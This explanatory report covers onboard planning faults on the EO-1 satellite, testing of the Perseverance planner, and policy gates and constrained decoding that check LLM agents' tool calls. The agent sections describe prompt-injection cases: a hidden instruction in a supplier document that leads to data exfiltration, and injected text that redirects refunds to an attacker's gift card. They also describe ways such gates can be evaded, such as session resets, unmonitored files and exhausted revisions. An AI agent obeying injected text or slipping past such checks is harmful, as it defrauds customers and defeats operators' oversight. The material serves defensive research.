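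In July 2003 the satellite ran plans sent from the ground, so the engineers could test the executive before they trusted the planner to work on board. They also tested the software's decisions to discard cloudy images by replacing the deletion with a dummy activity. The software recorded its decision, but the satellite still sent the image down, so staff could check whether the decision had been right. After each of these early tests, the recorder's processor restarted with its original software.

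To count as validated, the system had to succeed five times at each of four tasks: taking an image, sending data down, deciding which data to keep, and choosing a follow-up target. It completed the last of these on 14 May 2004, after two failed attempts in April. Five successes are weak evidence on their own. A system that fails one time in ten has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of succeeding five times in a row, and the EO-1 successes did not have to be consecutive. The later record is more informative, because the software had taken more than 3,000 further images by August 2005.

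### What went wrong in flight

In about 22 months of flight up to July 2005, the software had roughly 25 anomalies. Four of them caused the mission to lose images, and many had no effect on operations. Both NASA and Tran et al. report that modelling errors were the most common type. But the 14 cases in NASA's appendix include six software faults, five modelling errors and three operator mistakes, so the ranking must depend partly on cases the appendix leaves out.

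Tran and colleagues analyse four anomalies in detail. The clearest example of a bad rule dates from 15 July 2004 (14 July in NASA's account). EO-1 was due to send its stored images to Earth by X-band radio and then clear them from the recorder. SCL's model required the radio transceiver's current and voltage to be at the correct level before SCL could switch the transceiver on, but on the satellite those readings became valid only after it was on.

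SCL checked the readings while the transceiver was off, found them wrong and did not switch it on. The readings stayed wrong as a result, and SCL could have waited or retried forever without success. It then left the recorder uncleared because a separate rule required the downlink to finish first. This was correct and protected the images. Ground staff noticed the warnings, started the downlink by hand and received the data.

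The testbed had no transceiver. Its simulator supplied fixed readings that matched a transceiver already switched on, so the constraint passed on the ground. More tests with that simulator would not have revealed the problem. The engineers removed the constraint because no valid reading existed when SCL was supposed to check it.

They removed another constraint after 31 January 2005. Ground staff had made an unscheduled contact with the satellite and switched the transceiver on manually. CASPER's model allowed the transceiver to go only from off to on or from on to off. The next scheduled contact included a command to turn the transceiver on, but CASPER had registered it as already on, so it recorded a conflict and deleted the contact. The staff switched the transceiver off when they finished, which removed the conflict, but by then the start of the deleted contact was too close for CASPER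 to restore it safely.

Turning on a transceiver that was already on posed no risk to the satellite, so the engineers could drop the rule. Tran and colleagues suggest that CASPER could also have delayed its repair until the conflict became urgent, but the software for that was still experimental.

In the other two cases, the rules were reasonable but the information was wrong. On 1 April 2004 the software was supposed to copy parts of an image into memory and then run two programs to classify it. The copying succeeded, but a bug in the flight software's timekeeping made SCL record a failure. CASPER had already locked the first classification program and could not withdraw it, so SCL blocked it at the last check. The second program was not due for another hour, so CASPER could still remove it from the plan. Both layers worked as designed, but because of the false record they cancelled two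 programs that could have run.

On 26 February 2005, after the spacecraft took an image of Peru, the processor was so busy that SCL did not detect that an instrument cover had closed. SCL sent the close command again, which did no harm. For both cases, Tran and colleagues recommend checking more than one reading. Hyperion's cover, for example, has one sensor value for whether it is open or closed and another for how far open it is.

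Besides these four cases, which make the software look mainly overcautious, NASA describes others in which a rule failed to prevent a mistake. In August 2004, SCL stopped the recorder a couple of seconds too early, while the instruments were still collecting data. It had a rule against this, but its database had not yet received the instruments' current state. For some urgent commands, telemetry arrived too slowly for a full check, and the engineers left several checks out. The satellite then relied on the command sequence being right, much as it had before the experiment.

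The most damaging of the modelling anomalies in NASA's list began on 21 February 2005. While resolving an overlap between two observations, CASPER left the satellite in an unusual state that conflicted with every later observation. CASPER then deleted those observations, and the mission lost 11 images. No deletion broke a rule, but the planner could not detect that the state itself needed correcting.

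A similar overlap on 19 June 2005 provided good evidence for enforcing a rule in more than one layer. CASPER, the planner, committed an activity to open the instrument covers without the matching activity to close them. While they were still open, it commanded SCL, the executive, to turn the satellite back toward the Earth. SCL had its own rule that the covers must be closed before a turn, so it detected that they were open and closed them before turning.

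### When one mistake defeats every check

A common-cause error is a single mistake that makes several safeguards fail together. Suppose three checks each miss 1 violation in 100, and their misses are unrelated. The probability that all three miss the same violation is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or 1 in a million. Now suppose that for 1 violation in 1,000 the shared specification is wrong, so that all three checks allow it. The probability of a miss becomes

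0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.001001

which is about 1 in 1,000. A fourth check based on the same specification would reduce it only to about 0.00100001. The numbers are invented, but they show that the specification error sets a floor that more checks cannot lower.

On EO-1, the June 2005 rescue worked because the mistake was in CASPER's plan and SCL's rule was sound. If the engineers had left the rule about covers out of both models, SCL would have turned the satellite with the covers open, and only fault protection would have been left to protect the instruments from the sun. The X-band failure shows another kind of shared error, in which the engineers' false assumption about the transceiver's readings was in both the rule and the simulator that tested it.

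Comparing copies of a rule does not show which version is right. In the Hyperion calibration code, for example, the comment has "open" where the model and the generated check have "closed". Cichy and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy or link it to a fault in flight. To resolve it, an engineer would have to consult the instrument's procedures or one of its operators.

Sharing a model also has a benefit, since Chien and colleagues note that EO-1's separate planner and executive models were harder to validate than a single one would have been. The safety monitor was a reasonable compromise because it gave the engineers an independent copy of the most important constraints without adding a third model to the flight software.

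### Testing the Mars 2020 planner

Perseverance's engineers did most of their testing in spring 2022, more than a year after the rover landed. They translated the first release of the onboard planner into 154 requirements and tested them in 32 verification activities, each a group of related tests. A matrix recorded which activities provided evidence for each requirement. The requirements describe how the planner should behave, so the planner could meet all 154 without encoding every flight rule for the rover.

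Parjan and Gaines describe how engineers tested with increasingly realistic tools. Engineers first tried each test in a light simulator that ran the scheduling algorithm, which let them correct a badly designed test with little effort. They then ran it in a software copy of the rover that included the flight software and ran at six times real speed. For questions about performance or heating, they sometimes used a testbed with real rover computers, and for end-to-end tests they used a nearly identical rover on Earth. To decide whether a formal test had passed, an engineer looked beyond the automated checks, read through the warnings and simulated telemetry for anything unexpected, and presented the results for review.

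Several tests checked what happens to the rest of a plan when one activity fails. In one, activity C could run only if A had succeeded and B had finished, while D could run only if C had finished or was not in the schedule. An engineer forced A to fail. The planner dropped C, as the rule required, and still ran D. Without the "not in the schedule" option, A's failure would have removed D as well. Engineers test for this because a planner can satisfy every rule and still let a single problem spread through the whole plan, as EO-1's loss of 11 images shows.

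Another test used a condition requiring that activity X not be scheduled, when no activity X existed. Under the requirements, the planner treats this condition as false if X is missing from the current plan and the last two active ones, even though X is not scheduled. A mistyped identifier therefore holds an activity back, which people are likely to notice, instead of silently switching off the condition.

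Because of the late start, the engineers had real plans to test with. They used plans from sols 100 to 600, including some from a period of fast driving between sols 385 and 410. These plans served a purpose similar to that of the old command sequences on EO-1, but the engineers had to convert them for the new planner because staff had written them for fixed timetables.

Engineers identified and resolved 57 anomalies during the campaign. Several of the critical ones involved heating. The planner had to work out target temperatures and preheating times from several tables and track heating that continued while the rover slept. When the flight software changed, the engineers repeated a large share of the tests by hand and looked for differences from earlier runs. Parjan and Gaines wanted to automate a smaller, representative set of these tests.

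The engineers worked around some anomalies instead of fixing them in software, for example by adding a flight rule for the staff who prepare the rover's plans. Testing the planner therefore also added to the rules that people had to follow. The EO-1 engineers had faced the same choice. Chien and colleagues explain that a workaround limits what the mission can do or gives operators another chance to make a mistake, while a software patch can introduce new errors. Waiting for the next full release was also difficult on EO-1, because uploading one took three weeks.

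## How do coded policies check an agent's tool calls?

A policy gate sits between an agent and its tools and, like the executive on EO-1, can stop an action just before it runs.

A shop's customer-service agent might have two tools: `verify_identity`, which checks a customer's details against the shop's records, and `issue_refund`, which refunds money on an order. The shop's policy allows the agent to refund only verified customers, up to a total of $100 per order. Both conditions are harder to check than a limit on a single refund because they depend on earlier calls.

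### One call through the gate

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a policy gate called AgentCore Policy, which it released in full in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The gate is part of AgentCore Gateway, a server between the agent and its tools.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains why the checks sit in a gateway, outside both the model's prompt and the tools' code. Text hidden in a tool's result can lead the model to ignore a rule in its prompt. Checks written into each tool are more robust, but they become hard to audit once they are scattered across many services. A gateway gives auditors a single place to look. It checks only the calls that go through it, so it doesn't protect a tool that the agent can reach by another route.

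Suppose the model writes a call to refund $60 on order 1001. The gateway intercepts the request before it reaches the refund tool and collects the facts that the rules can refer to: the user's identity, the tool's name, the gateway the request came through, and the call's arguments. The identity is more reliable than the arguments because it comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, whereas the model itself wrote the amount and the order number. A rule can reject an amount that is too large, but it can't establish from the call alone that 1001 is the order the customer complained about.

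The policy engine compares these facts with the shop's rules. In Cedar, AWS's open-source language for authorization rules, a limit on each refund could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) when { context.input.amount <= 100 };
```

A `permit` rule allows a call if its conditions hold. The amount here is 60, so the engine allows the call and the gateway passes it to the refund tool. The gateway also logs every decision, as AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes, so staff can review both refused and allowed calls.

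When a gate denies a call, the tool doesn't run, and the agent usually gets an error instead of a result. Two other AWS products differ in how much detail that error gives. Rex checks every system operation that a script attempts and returns an access-denied exception when a rule forbids one, according to Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026). Strands Box, a sandbox for agents, gives more detail. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an agent could post at most three messages to a chat service in ten minutes. The error for the fourth message named the rule, so the agent could work out that it had to wait.

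AgentCore can also apply its rules before the model proposes a tool call. When the agent requests the list of tools, the gateway leaves out any tool that the rules would deny in every case.

### Default deny, and why a forbid overrides a permit

AgentCore Policy blocks every call when it has no rules. If a developer adds a tool that deletes customer accounts and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent can't use the tool. Someone will probably notice a missing permission because work stops, but a missing prohibition can go unnoticed until the agent does damage. Perseverance's planner similarly holds back an activity if its condition is mistyped.

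Cedar also has `forbid` rules, which override any permit. In an AWS example, one rule permits refunds below $500 and another forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. A $200 refund on a 120-day-old order matches both, and the engine denies it regardless of which rule it evaluates first. A security team can therefore add a prohibition without finding every permit that conflicts with it, and permits added later can't override it.

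But one careless forbid rule can stop legitimate work. In another of AWS's examples, a permit rule lets customers with gold status have refunds below $100, while a forbid rule blocks refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Together, the rules leave gold customers with no refunds. A program called Cedar Analysis translates the rules into logical formulas and finds such conflicts before the rules take effect.

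Cedar Analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. Suppose a rule allows bulk discounts on 50 or more items, except for limited editions, and an editor narrows the exception to limited editions in orders of more than 200 items. Cedar Analysis reports that the new version is more permissive, even though the added condition looks like a restriction. A discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items was forbidden before the edit and is allowed after it.

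These checks compare rules with each other and with the tools' declared arguments. If the shop meant to set a $100 limit but someone typed $1,000, the rule would still pass. Similarly, a wrong limit in EO-1's domain model would have carried over into the checks generated from it.

### Two refunds of $60

Cedar evaluates one request at a time. If the agent refunds $60 for a late delivery and then $60 for a damaged item in the same order, each call is under the $100 limit, but the shop has paid $120 in total. Nothing in the second call reveals the problem, so the gate has to keep a record of earlier calls.

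In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a policy language that extends Cedar with conditions on what the agent has already done. The engine records a request event for each call it authorizes, a response event when a tool succeeds, and an error event when a call is denied or a tool fails. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, AgentCore supports Dogwood, and existing Cedar rules still work in it.

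The shop can now permit a refund only if `verify_identity` succeeded earlier in the session. It can also forbid any refund that would bring the total requested on that order, including the current call, above $100.

| Call, in order | What the history shows | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $60 | No verification | Deny |
| Verify identity | No condition applies | Allow |
| Refund $60 | Verified, total $60 | Allow |
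| Refund $60 | Verified, total $120 | Deny |
| Refund $40 | Verified, total $100 | Allow |

The final refund goes through because the engine recorded the denied $60 as an error, which the total leaves out.

The effect of a spending cap depends on whether the rule adds up requests or responses. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) repeats AWS's example of an agent that sends three transfers of $2,000 at once under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up responses, none has arrived when the engine checks the transfers, so it allows all three. If the rule adds up requests, the engine denies the third. But a request counts even if the payment fails. If the payment system fails during an authorized $60 refund, the engine would deny a second attempt even though the customer has received nothing.

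The word "total" also covers more in the shop's policy than it does in AgentCore. The engine adds up calls only within one session, and a condition can look back at most 24 hours, so a customer who returns on Wednesday could receive another $100 on the same order. The calling application chooses the session number and can reset the count by starting a new session. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that such limits are not a security control against a caller who controls the session number. An ordinary update to a history rule also resets the count, because AgentCore then ends open sessions.

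CASPER, EO-1's planner, could act on a running total earlier than the gate can, because it forecast how full the data recorder would be and could rearrange the plan. The gate can check only past calls and the current one. If the agent pays $60 for a late delivery and the customer then reports $90 of broken goods, the gate can only refuse the $90 refund for exceeding the limit, even if the shop would rather have paid that one.

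SCL could also check the 63-file limit against the recorder's actual count, whereas a session history contains only calls that passed through the gate. If a member of staff refunds an order by hand, the history doesn't show it. A sounder check would read the amount already refunded from the shop's own database:

refunded so far + requested amount ≤ $100

This has the same form as SCL's check and works across sessions, provided the database updates its figure before it accepts another refund.

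### What the Cedar family covers now

AWS's documentation gives working rules for steps that must happen in order, approvals that expire after one use, waiting periods, and pairs of actions that exclude each other. A rule can require multiple approvals, but it counts events, so one manager approving twice would satisfy a requirement for two. Each policy engine can hold 25 history rules, each with at most three history operators. Developers can first log a rule's decisions without enforcing them.

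Since June 2026, a rule can also use the output of AWS's Guardrails, which look for things like injected instructions and sensitive data (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). The engine still applies the rule exactly, but a decision that uses this output is only as reliable as the detector.

Cedar's formal analysis does not work on Dogwood's history conditions. According to InfoQ, AWS built a separate language for this reason. The shop can prove that its limit on a single refund never conflicts with another Cedar rule, but it can't prove this for its limit on the total. As of August, the plans for Dogwood still included rules on what must eventually happen, such as sending a receipt after every refund, and rules for several agents working together.

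Strands Box applies Dogwood inside a sandbox on the developer's own computer. It keeps one history for shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic. A rule can therefore block outgoing web requests once the agent has read customer data, whether it read the data with a shell command or a script. Files that a developer shares directly with the agent bypass the policy engine and do not appear in the history.

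Writing the rules also takes work. In December 2026 AWS previewed Greenlight, in which a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures and logs. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that the service flags conflicts and lists which recorded calls a proposed rule would have blocked. Like the old command sequences on EO-1, these logs cover only past work, so they don't include dangerous calls that nobody has made yet.

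### Triggers, order and dependence

Researchers have designed rule languages that express some of these conditions more directly. According to *Think Before You Act* (2026), each rule in AgentSpec, by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, consists of a trigger, predicates and an enforcement action. In the shop, the trigger would be a proposed refund, the predicate would test whether the customer is still unverified, and the enforcement action would stop the call.

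Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, object that such rules cannot refer to the data behind the tools. The refund agent could verify Ann, refund Bob's order, and still satisfy a rule that verification must come first. Their system, Agent-C, has a `before` rule that can query the shop's records. In their example, an agent may open an order only if it has already looked up a user by email, the lookup found someone, and that person owns the order.

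Agent-C keeps a trace of the agent's calls, their results and the relevant data. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace, translates the rules into a logical formula and uses a solver to check whether the longer trace still satisfies them. It can also intervene while the model is writing the call, which makes it partly a form of constrained decoding.

In Kamath and colleagues' tests on customer-service tasks, open-weight models without guardrails conformed to the policy 37.79% of the time on average. Conformance rose to 82.27% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. AgentSpec's score depends partly on how well Kamath's team, a competitor, wrote its rules.

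An earlier event may also matter because it influenced the current call, which time order alone doesn't show. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which records events as a graph in which a link means that one event may have influenced another. FORGE's rules are written in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones.

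In one example, a user asks an agent to summarize a supplier's document and email the summary, but the document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an attacker. The agent reads the document, opens a confidential file and tries to send an email. FORGE labels the document as untrusted and the file as secret, and each label spreads to everything that depends on the item it marks. One rule then denies any external message that carries both labels. The agent can still use the email tool to send a message based only on public information.

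FORGE treats the model as a black box, so it infers what an action depends on from what the agent had read beforehand. An email that doesn't use the confidential file may still count as depending on it. The labels must also be correct. In Datalog, any fact the system can't derive counts as false, so if nobody labels the supplier's document as untrusted, the rule treats it as safe. A rule that denies refunds without an approval errs in the safer direction, since a missing approval record leads to a denial.

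### LeanGuard on τ²-bench

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote a gate in Lean 4, a programming language in which authors can also prove theorems about their code. LeanGuard allows a call only if

(*p*₁ or *p*₂ or …) and (*r*₁ and *r*₂ and …) and not (*f*₁ or *f*₂ or …) and no check has failed to run

where each *p* is a permit, each *r* a requirement and each *f* a prohibition that applies to the call. The last condition closes a common gap. Suppose a rule allows refunds unless the account has a fraud flag, and the database doesn't respond. A careless program could treat the missing flag as "no fraud" and allow the refund. LeanGuard treats it as an error and denies the call.

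A rule can require that something happened earlier, happened at the previous relevant event, or has stayed true since a given event. LeanGuard takes its facts from the database and its own log, never from the conversation, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by saying the customer agreed. It also records each call before sending it to the tool, and keeps any spending limit reserved until the result is known.

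Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's decisions always match a separate mathematical definition of the rule language. The proof doesn't cover the content of the rules, which a language model drafted from the written policies and people then corrected. If a rule was lost in that process, the program won't enforce it.

They tested the gate, with 45 rules for 43 tools, on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written policies for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Five small and medium-sized Qwen models made at least 33 calls that broke the encoded rules and changed data when they ran without the gate, and none when they ran with it. Those calls occurred in 28 conversations, about 2% of the total.

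The number of calls LeanGuard blocked is a poor measure of the harm it prevented. It stopped 1,702 calls over two sets of runs, but many were retries of a denied call or malformed calls, such as telephone-company agents trying to use tools on the customer's own device. The figure of 33, by contrast, includes only calls that took effect.

### Breaking the rules and doing harm

The zero in LeanGuard's results covers only the encoded rules. Sankar and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each conversation broke the original written policy, including the parts they had not encoded. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without the gate and 5.6% with it. When they audited flagged conversations from runs with the gate, they found rules missing from the code and incorrect records of customer consent, but also mistakes by the judge. It had wrongly flagged 18 activations of a roaming service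 that the gate had correctly allowed because the customer was abroad.

LeanGuard verifies that a record of the customer's consent exists and that the agent has not used it before, but it does not prove that the customer consented. In the tests, a second model made that judgment by reading the conversation, and the gate could not detect the model's mistakes.

An agent can also do harm without making a forbidden tool call. Some attacks in DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, target what the agent tells the customer. In customer service and travel, these attacks succeeded in 30.2% of conversations with LeanGuard and 41.0% without it. In medical tasks, an attacker could get the agent to give advice that ignored an allergy, without any tool call.

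Agent-C's published refund rule shows how encoding a written policy can leave a gap. The written policy says that a refund must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The encoded version accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". Kamath and colleagues call it a faithful translation, but the rule by itself would accept a gift card that belongs to someone else. LeanGuard's opening example is such an attack, in which injected text directs money to the attacker's gift card. Another check in the refund tool might stop the attack, but a score of 100% against the encoded rule would not reveal the gap.

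The shop's policy has a similar limit. It allows the agent to refund $90 to a verified customer even if the parcel arrived on time and intact.

### Does a gate make the agent less useful?

A strict gate can block most of an agent's legitimate work. On DTap, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Sankar and colleagues had let the agents read data but not change it, so tasks that required a change failed. This restriction also provided some of the protection against attacks. The telephone-company tasks rarely required a change, and there the success rate on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75% while that of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

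In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that gates can instead raise task success. They tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on the airline part of τ²-bench. In 78% of its failures, no tool reported an error, but the database ended up wrong. For example, the agent might request a ticket cancellation that the policy did not allow, and the tool would carry it out.

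In one experiment, four short coded checks read the database before each change. The agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat with 750 new runs. The gain was largest on tasks where a check blocked a change, from 13.8% to 33.1%. With GPT-5.2, a stronger model, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that test was not repeated.

The scoring explains much of this. τ²-bench compares the final database with the correct one, so a forbidden cancellation makes the task fail, while blocking it gives the agent a chance to finish correctly. Kamath and colleagues report smaller gains with Agent-C, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. They count a task as successful only if the agent also followed the policy. If a shop scored its agent by the number of satisfied customers, the same gate could lower the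 score.

Nearly all of the benefit in Reddy and colleagues' study came from the gate for cancellations. It blocked 161 calls, all of them wrong according to the benchmark's correct solutions. The gate for baggage blocked 42 calls, but 40 of them were part of the correct solution. The researchers also removed gates one at a time from a set of five. Success fell when they removed the cancellation gate and rose when they removed any of the others, including one that had blocked nine calls, all correctly. Blocking a wrong call evidently doesn't ensure that the agent then finds a better one.

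The gates gave no benefit where the tools already enforced the policy. On eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be chance, and a bug in one gate blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. Reddy and colleagues also designed their gates to let a call through if the gate itself crashed, the opposite of LeanGuard's design. This avoids false refusals in an experiment but is risky for refunds.

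The information an agent receives with a denial affects what it does next. In one airline task, the agent kept making calls that the gate rejected, and it failed all five runs. Reddy and colleagues' gates always returned a reason, so their results don't separate the effect of the block from the effect of the explanation. Sankar and colleagues separated the two effects by varying LeanGuard's message. In one set of runs, LeanGuard reported only that the call had not run. In another, it named the broken rule and added a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm.

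| τ²-bench, all five models | No gate | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls blocked | – | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | – | 34 | 48 |

Bare denial reduced task success by an amount unlikely to be due to chance. With feedback, the reduction was smaller and could be due to chance. The improvement in task success from adding feedback could also be due to chance, but the rise in recovered actions, from 5.5% to 9.1% of those denied, probably isn't. Feedback thus seems to recover some of the task success lost to a gate, at least for these models. In both cases, most denied actions never went ahead, including many that should not have.

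*Think Before You Act* tested a gate that combines coded checks with a second model's judgment and gives the agent feedback. All eight models improved on the telephone-company tasks, and the share of tasks they solved in all three attempts rose by 16.9 percentage points on average. On the airline tasks, that share rose for four models and fell for two. Much of the telephone-company gain may come from a check that stops the agent from giving up too early, which has little to do with forbidden actions. The gate also lets a call through once the agent has used up its revisions, so an agent that keeps proposing a forbidden call can still break the policy.

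LeanGuard can also search automatically for a permitted version of a denied call. If a customer has already had $60 of a $100 allowance and the agent proposes another $60, the search could suggest $40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. Sankar and colleagues ran this search on 252 denials that different arguments might have fixed, and found a provably permitted alternative for 88 of them, typically in two milliseconds. Most of these alternatives sent a refund to the original payment method. They ran the search only after the conversations had ended, so no agent received a suggestion. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent had later made the same correction on its own. It completed the task in 16 of those 22 cases, compared with 7 of the other 66.

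## Can rules be built into what a language model generates?

A policy gate blocks a forbidden tool call after the model has written it. Constrained decoding restricts the model's output during generation, so the model never writes the forbidden call. A flight planner does something similar when it leaves a forbidden activity out of the plan instead of relying on the executive to stop it.

### Masking the next token

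A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks the next token from that distribution. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes how to restrict this choice with a formal grammar, which defines exactly which strings are valid. A parser uses the grammar and the text so far to find the tokens that may come next. The software then masks every other token, which means setting its probability to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

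Let *p*(*t*) be the model's probability for token *t* after the text so far. Let *a*(*t*) be 1 if some valid output starts with that text followed by *t*, and 0 otherwise. The masked probability is

*q*(*t*) = *a*(*t*) *p*(*t*) / [*a*(*t*₁) *p*(*t*₁) + *a*(*t*₂) *p*(*t*₂) + …]

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the shop's agent is about to name a tool, each tool name is a single token, and a rule forbids refunds for now.

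| Tool | Model's probability | Probability with refunds masked |
|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund` | 0.70 | 0 |
| `verify_identity` | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| `cancel_order` | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The agent can't call the refund tool, whatever the customer writes. But it is now more than three times as likely to cancel the order, which the customer may not want. Masking keeps the 2:1 ratio between the two remaining tools, and that ratio may be a poor guide when the model gave both a low probability. A gate would have returned an error for the model to read before its next attempt, but a mask on its own returns nothing, so the model continues as if it would have picked cancellation without the mask. Developers can reduce the risk of an unwanted cancellation by always permitting a harmless alternative, such as asking the customer a question.

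Masking also requires the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Kamath and colleagues note that commercial providers don't expose these, so a developer using a closed model through one of them can't add their own mask.

### Which rules fit in a mask

A grammar can guarantee that a tool call has correctly placed brackets and names a tool that exists. It can also restrict arguments, for example by requiring the refund amount to be a number from 0 to 100. An argument that meets these restrictions can still be false. If `cancel_order` requires a reason from a fixed list and the customer's real reason isn't on it, the grammar forces the model to give a false one.

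A grammar for tool calls does not include whether the customer has passed an identity check. Other software has to look that up in the shop's records and change what the model may generate accordingly.

Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues' system, enforces these kinds of rule at different times. With an open-weight model, it has the model generate a tool name and then the arguments one by one. If an argument has the wrong type, such as a word where the tool needs a number, Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another. Once the call is complete, Agent-C's solver checks it against the rules. If the call would break one, Agent-C discards everything back to the tool name and tries again, with a penalty on the choice that failed.

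Agent-C therefore checks the rules about order and records after the model has written a whole call, rather than by masking individual tokens. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C rejects it before it reaches a tool. After a set number of failed attempts, it substitutes a harmless call that records an error message for the model to read. With a closed model, Agent-C can only request the entire call again, which means processing the whole prompt each time.

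Building rules into generation does not have to make an agent less useful. With Agent-C, agents using the open-weight model Qwen3-32B completed 53.3% of retail tasks without breaking the policy, compared with 25.5% with no guardrail.

Rules about future actions are harder to enforce this way. Agent-C can express the rule that an agent must close every file it opens. When the model tries to end the session, the solver checks whether any of those files are still open. If any are, the session ends with an error status and the files stay open.

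### How masking distorts the model's choices

When the output is a single token, masking works as intended because the permitted options keep their relative probabilities. *AdapTrack* (2025) sets the same goal for longer outputs. If one valid output is twice as likely as another without the constraint, it should still be twice as likely with it. Masking one token at a time does not preserve these ratios.

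Real tool names often take several tokens. Suppose the shop also has a tool for store credit, `issue_credit`, which no rule restricts. The model gives it a probability of 0.01 and gives `issue_refund` 0.69, so the shared first token, `issue`, has 0.70. The mask must allow `issue` because a permitted tool starts with it. At the next step the mask blocks `refund`, leaving only `credit`, so the agent issues store credit with probability 0.70. If the software had removed refunds and rescaled the probabilities of the complete names, the probability of store credit would have been 0.01/0.31, or about 0.03.

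Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect on a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They prompted Mixtral-8x7B to write a binary string ending in 1, which it did about 90% of the time. They then applied a grammar that allowed any five-digit string starting with 1, but only 00000 among those starting with 0. Under this grammar, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The model generated 0 as its first digit about half the time, and the grammar then forced it to complete the string as 00000.

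The correct probability for each token depends on what is likely to follow it:

*q**(*t*) ∝ *p*(*t*) × *c*(*t*)

Here *c*(*t*) is the probability that the model would produce a valid output if it continued without constraints after *t*. Park and colleagues call this expected future grammaticality. Masking treats *c*(*t*) as 1 whenever it is above zero. In the shop example, *c* for the token `issue` is 0.01/0.70, or about 0.014, but masking treats it as 1.

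A model can also reach a dead end, where no next token is valid. An exact parser prevents this by allowing only tokens that can still lead to a valid output. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that a simpler check, which rejects only tokens that cause an immediate error, may leave the model at a point where every next token is an error and the software has to backtrack.

Tokens also don't always line up with the symbols of a grammar. For instance, one token may contain the end of a word and the bracket after it. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that handling this mismatch badly can substantially reduce accuracy, even though every output follows the grammar.

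### Correcting the distortion

Computing *c*(*t*) exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is impractical. Software could instead generate complete outputs without a mask and discard the invalid ones. This gives the right distribution but is very slow when most outputs are invalid.

Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, improves its estimates with each sample. After issuing store credit once, it would record that nearly all the probability after `issue` belonged to a forbidden tool, and would then choose `issue` far less often. But the first sample is no better than one from ordinary masking, and an agent usually needs only one tool call at a time. On some of Park and colleagues' test problems, the estimates had barely improved after 2,000 samples.

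In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid this delay by training a small correction model in advance. They collect 1,000 unconstrained outputs for a grammar and record the parser's state at each token and whether the finished output was valid. The correction model learns to estimate *c*(*t*) from these records. They tested it with a 7-billion-parameter language model on 14 grammars for short formulas. A simple version of the correction brought the outputs closer to the correct distribution than masking did on 12 of the 14. The remaining error, measured by KL divergence, was on average between a fifth and a quarter of masking's.

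The correction added no delay on those grammars, where an output took 2.5 seconds on average, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. Masking was probably slower because its early choices sometimes force the model into longer outputs. On database queries, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one output under the full grammar. But Özgü and colleagues tried only four queries, and on one of them plain masking was closest to the correct distribution.

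*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model itself with the mask on and rewards complete outputs, so the model adapts to the constraint.

These corrections restore the model's own preferences among valid outputs, and those preferences may be wrong. On one of Park and colleagues' programming problems, 1,588 of ASAp's 2,000 samples were correct, compared with 12 for masking. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it produced 69 correct samples and masking produced 363. The corrections would also leave `cancel_order` at 0.33 in the first shop example, because that is the model's true relative preference. If a hidden instruction in a document had made cancellation more likely, the corrections would preserve that too.

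A constraint can help considerably when it closely matches the task. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that such a constraint helped a small model, Gemma-2-2B, more than a larger one, Qwen-2.5-32B. The more capable model presumably made fewer of the mistakes that the constraint prevents.

### Rules over time for robots

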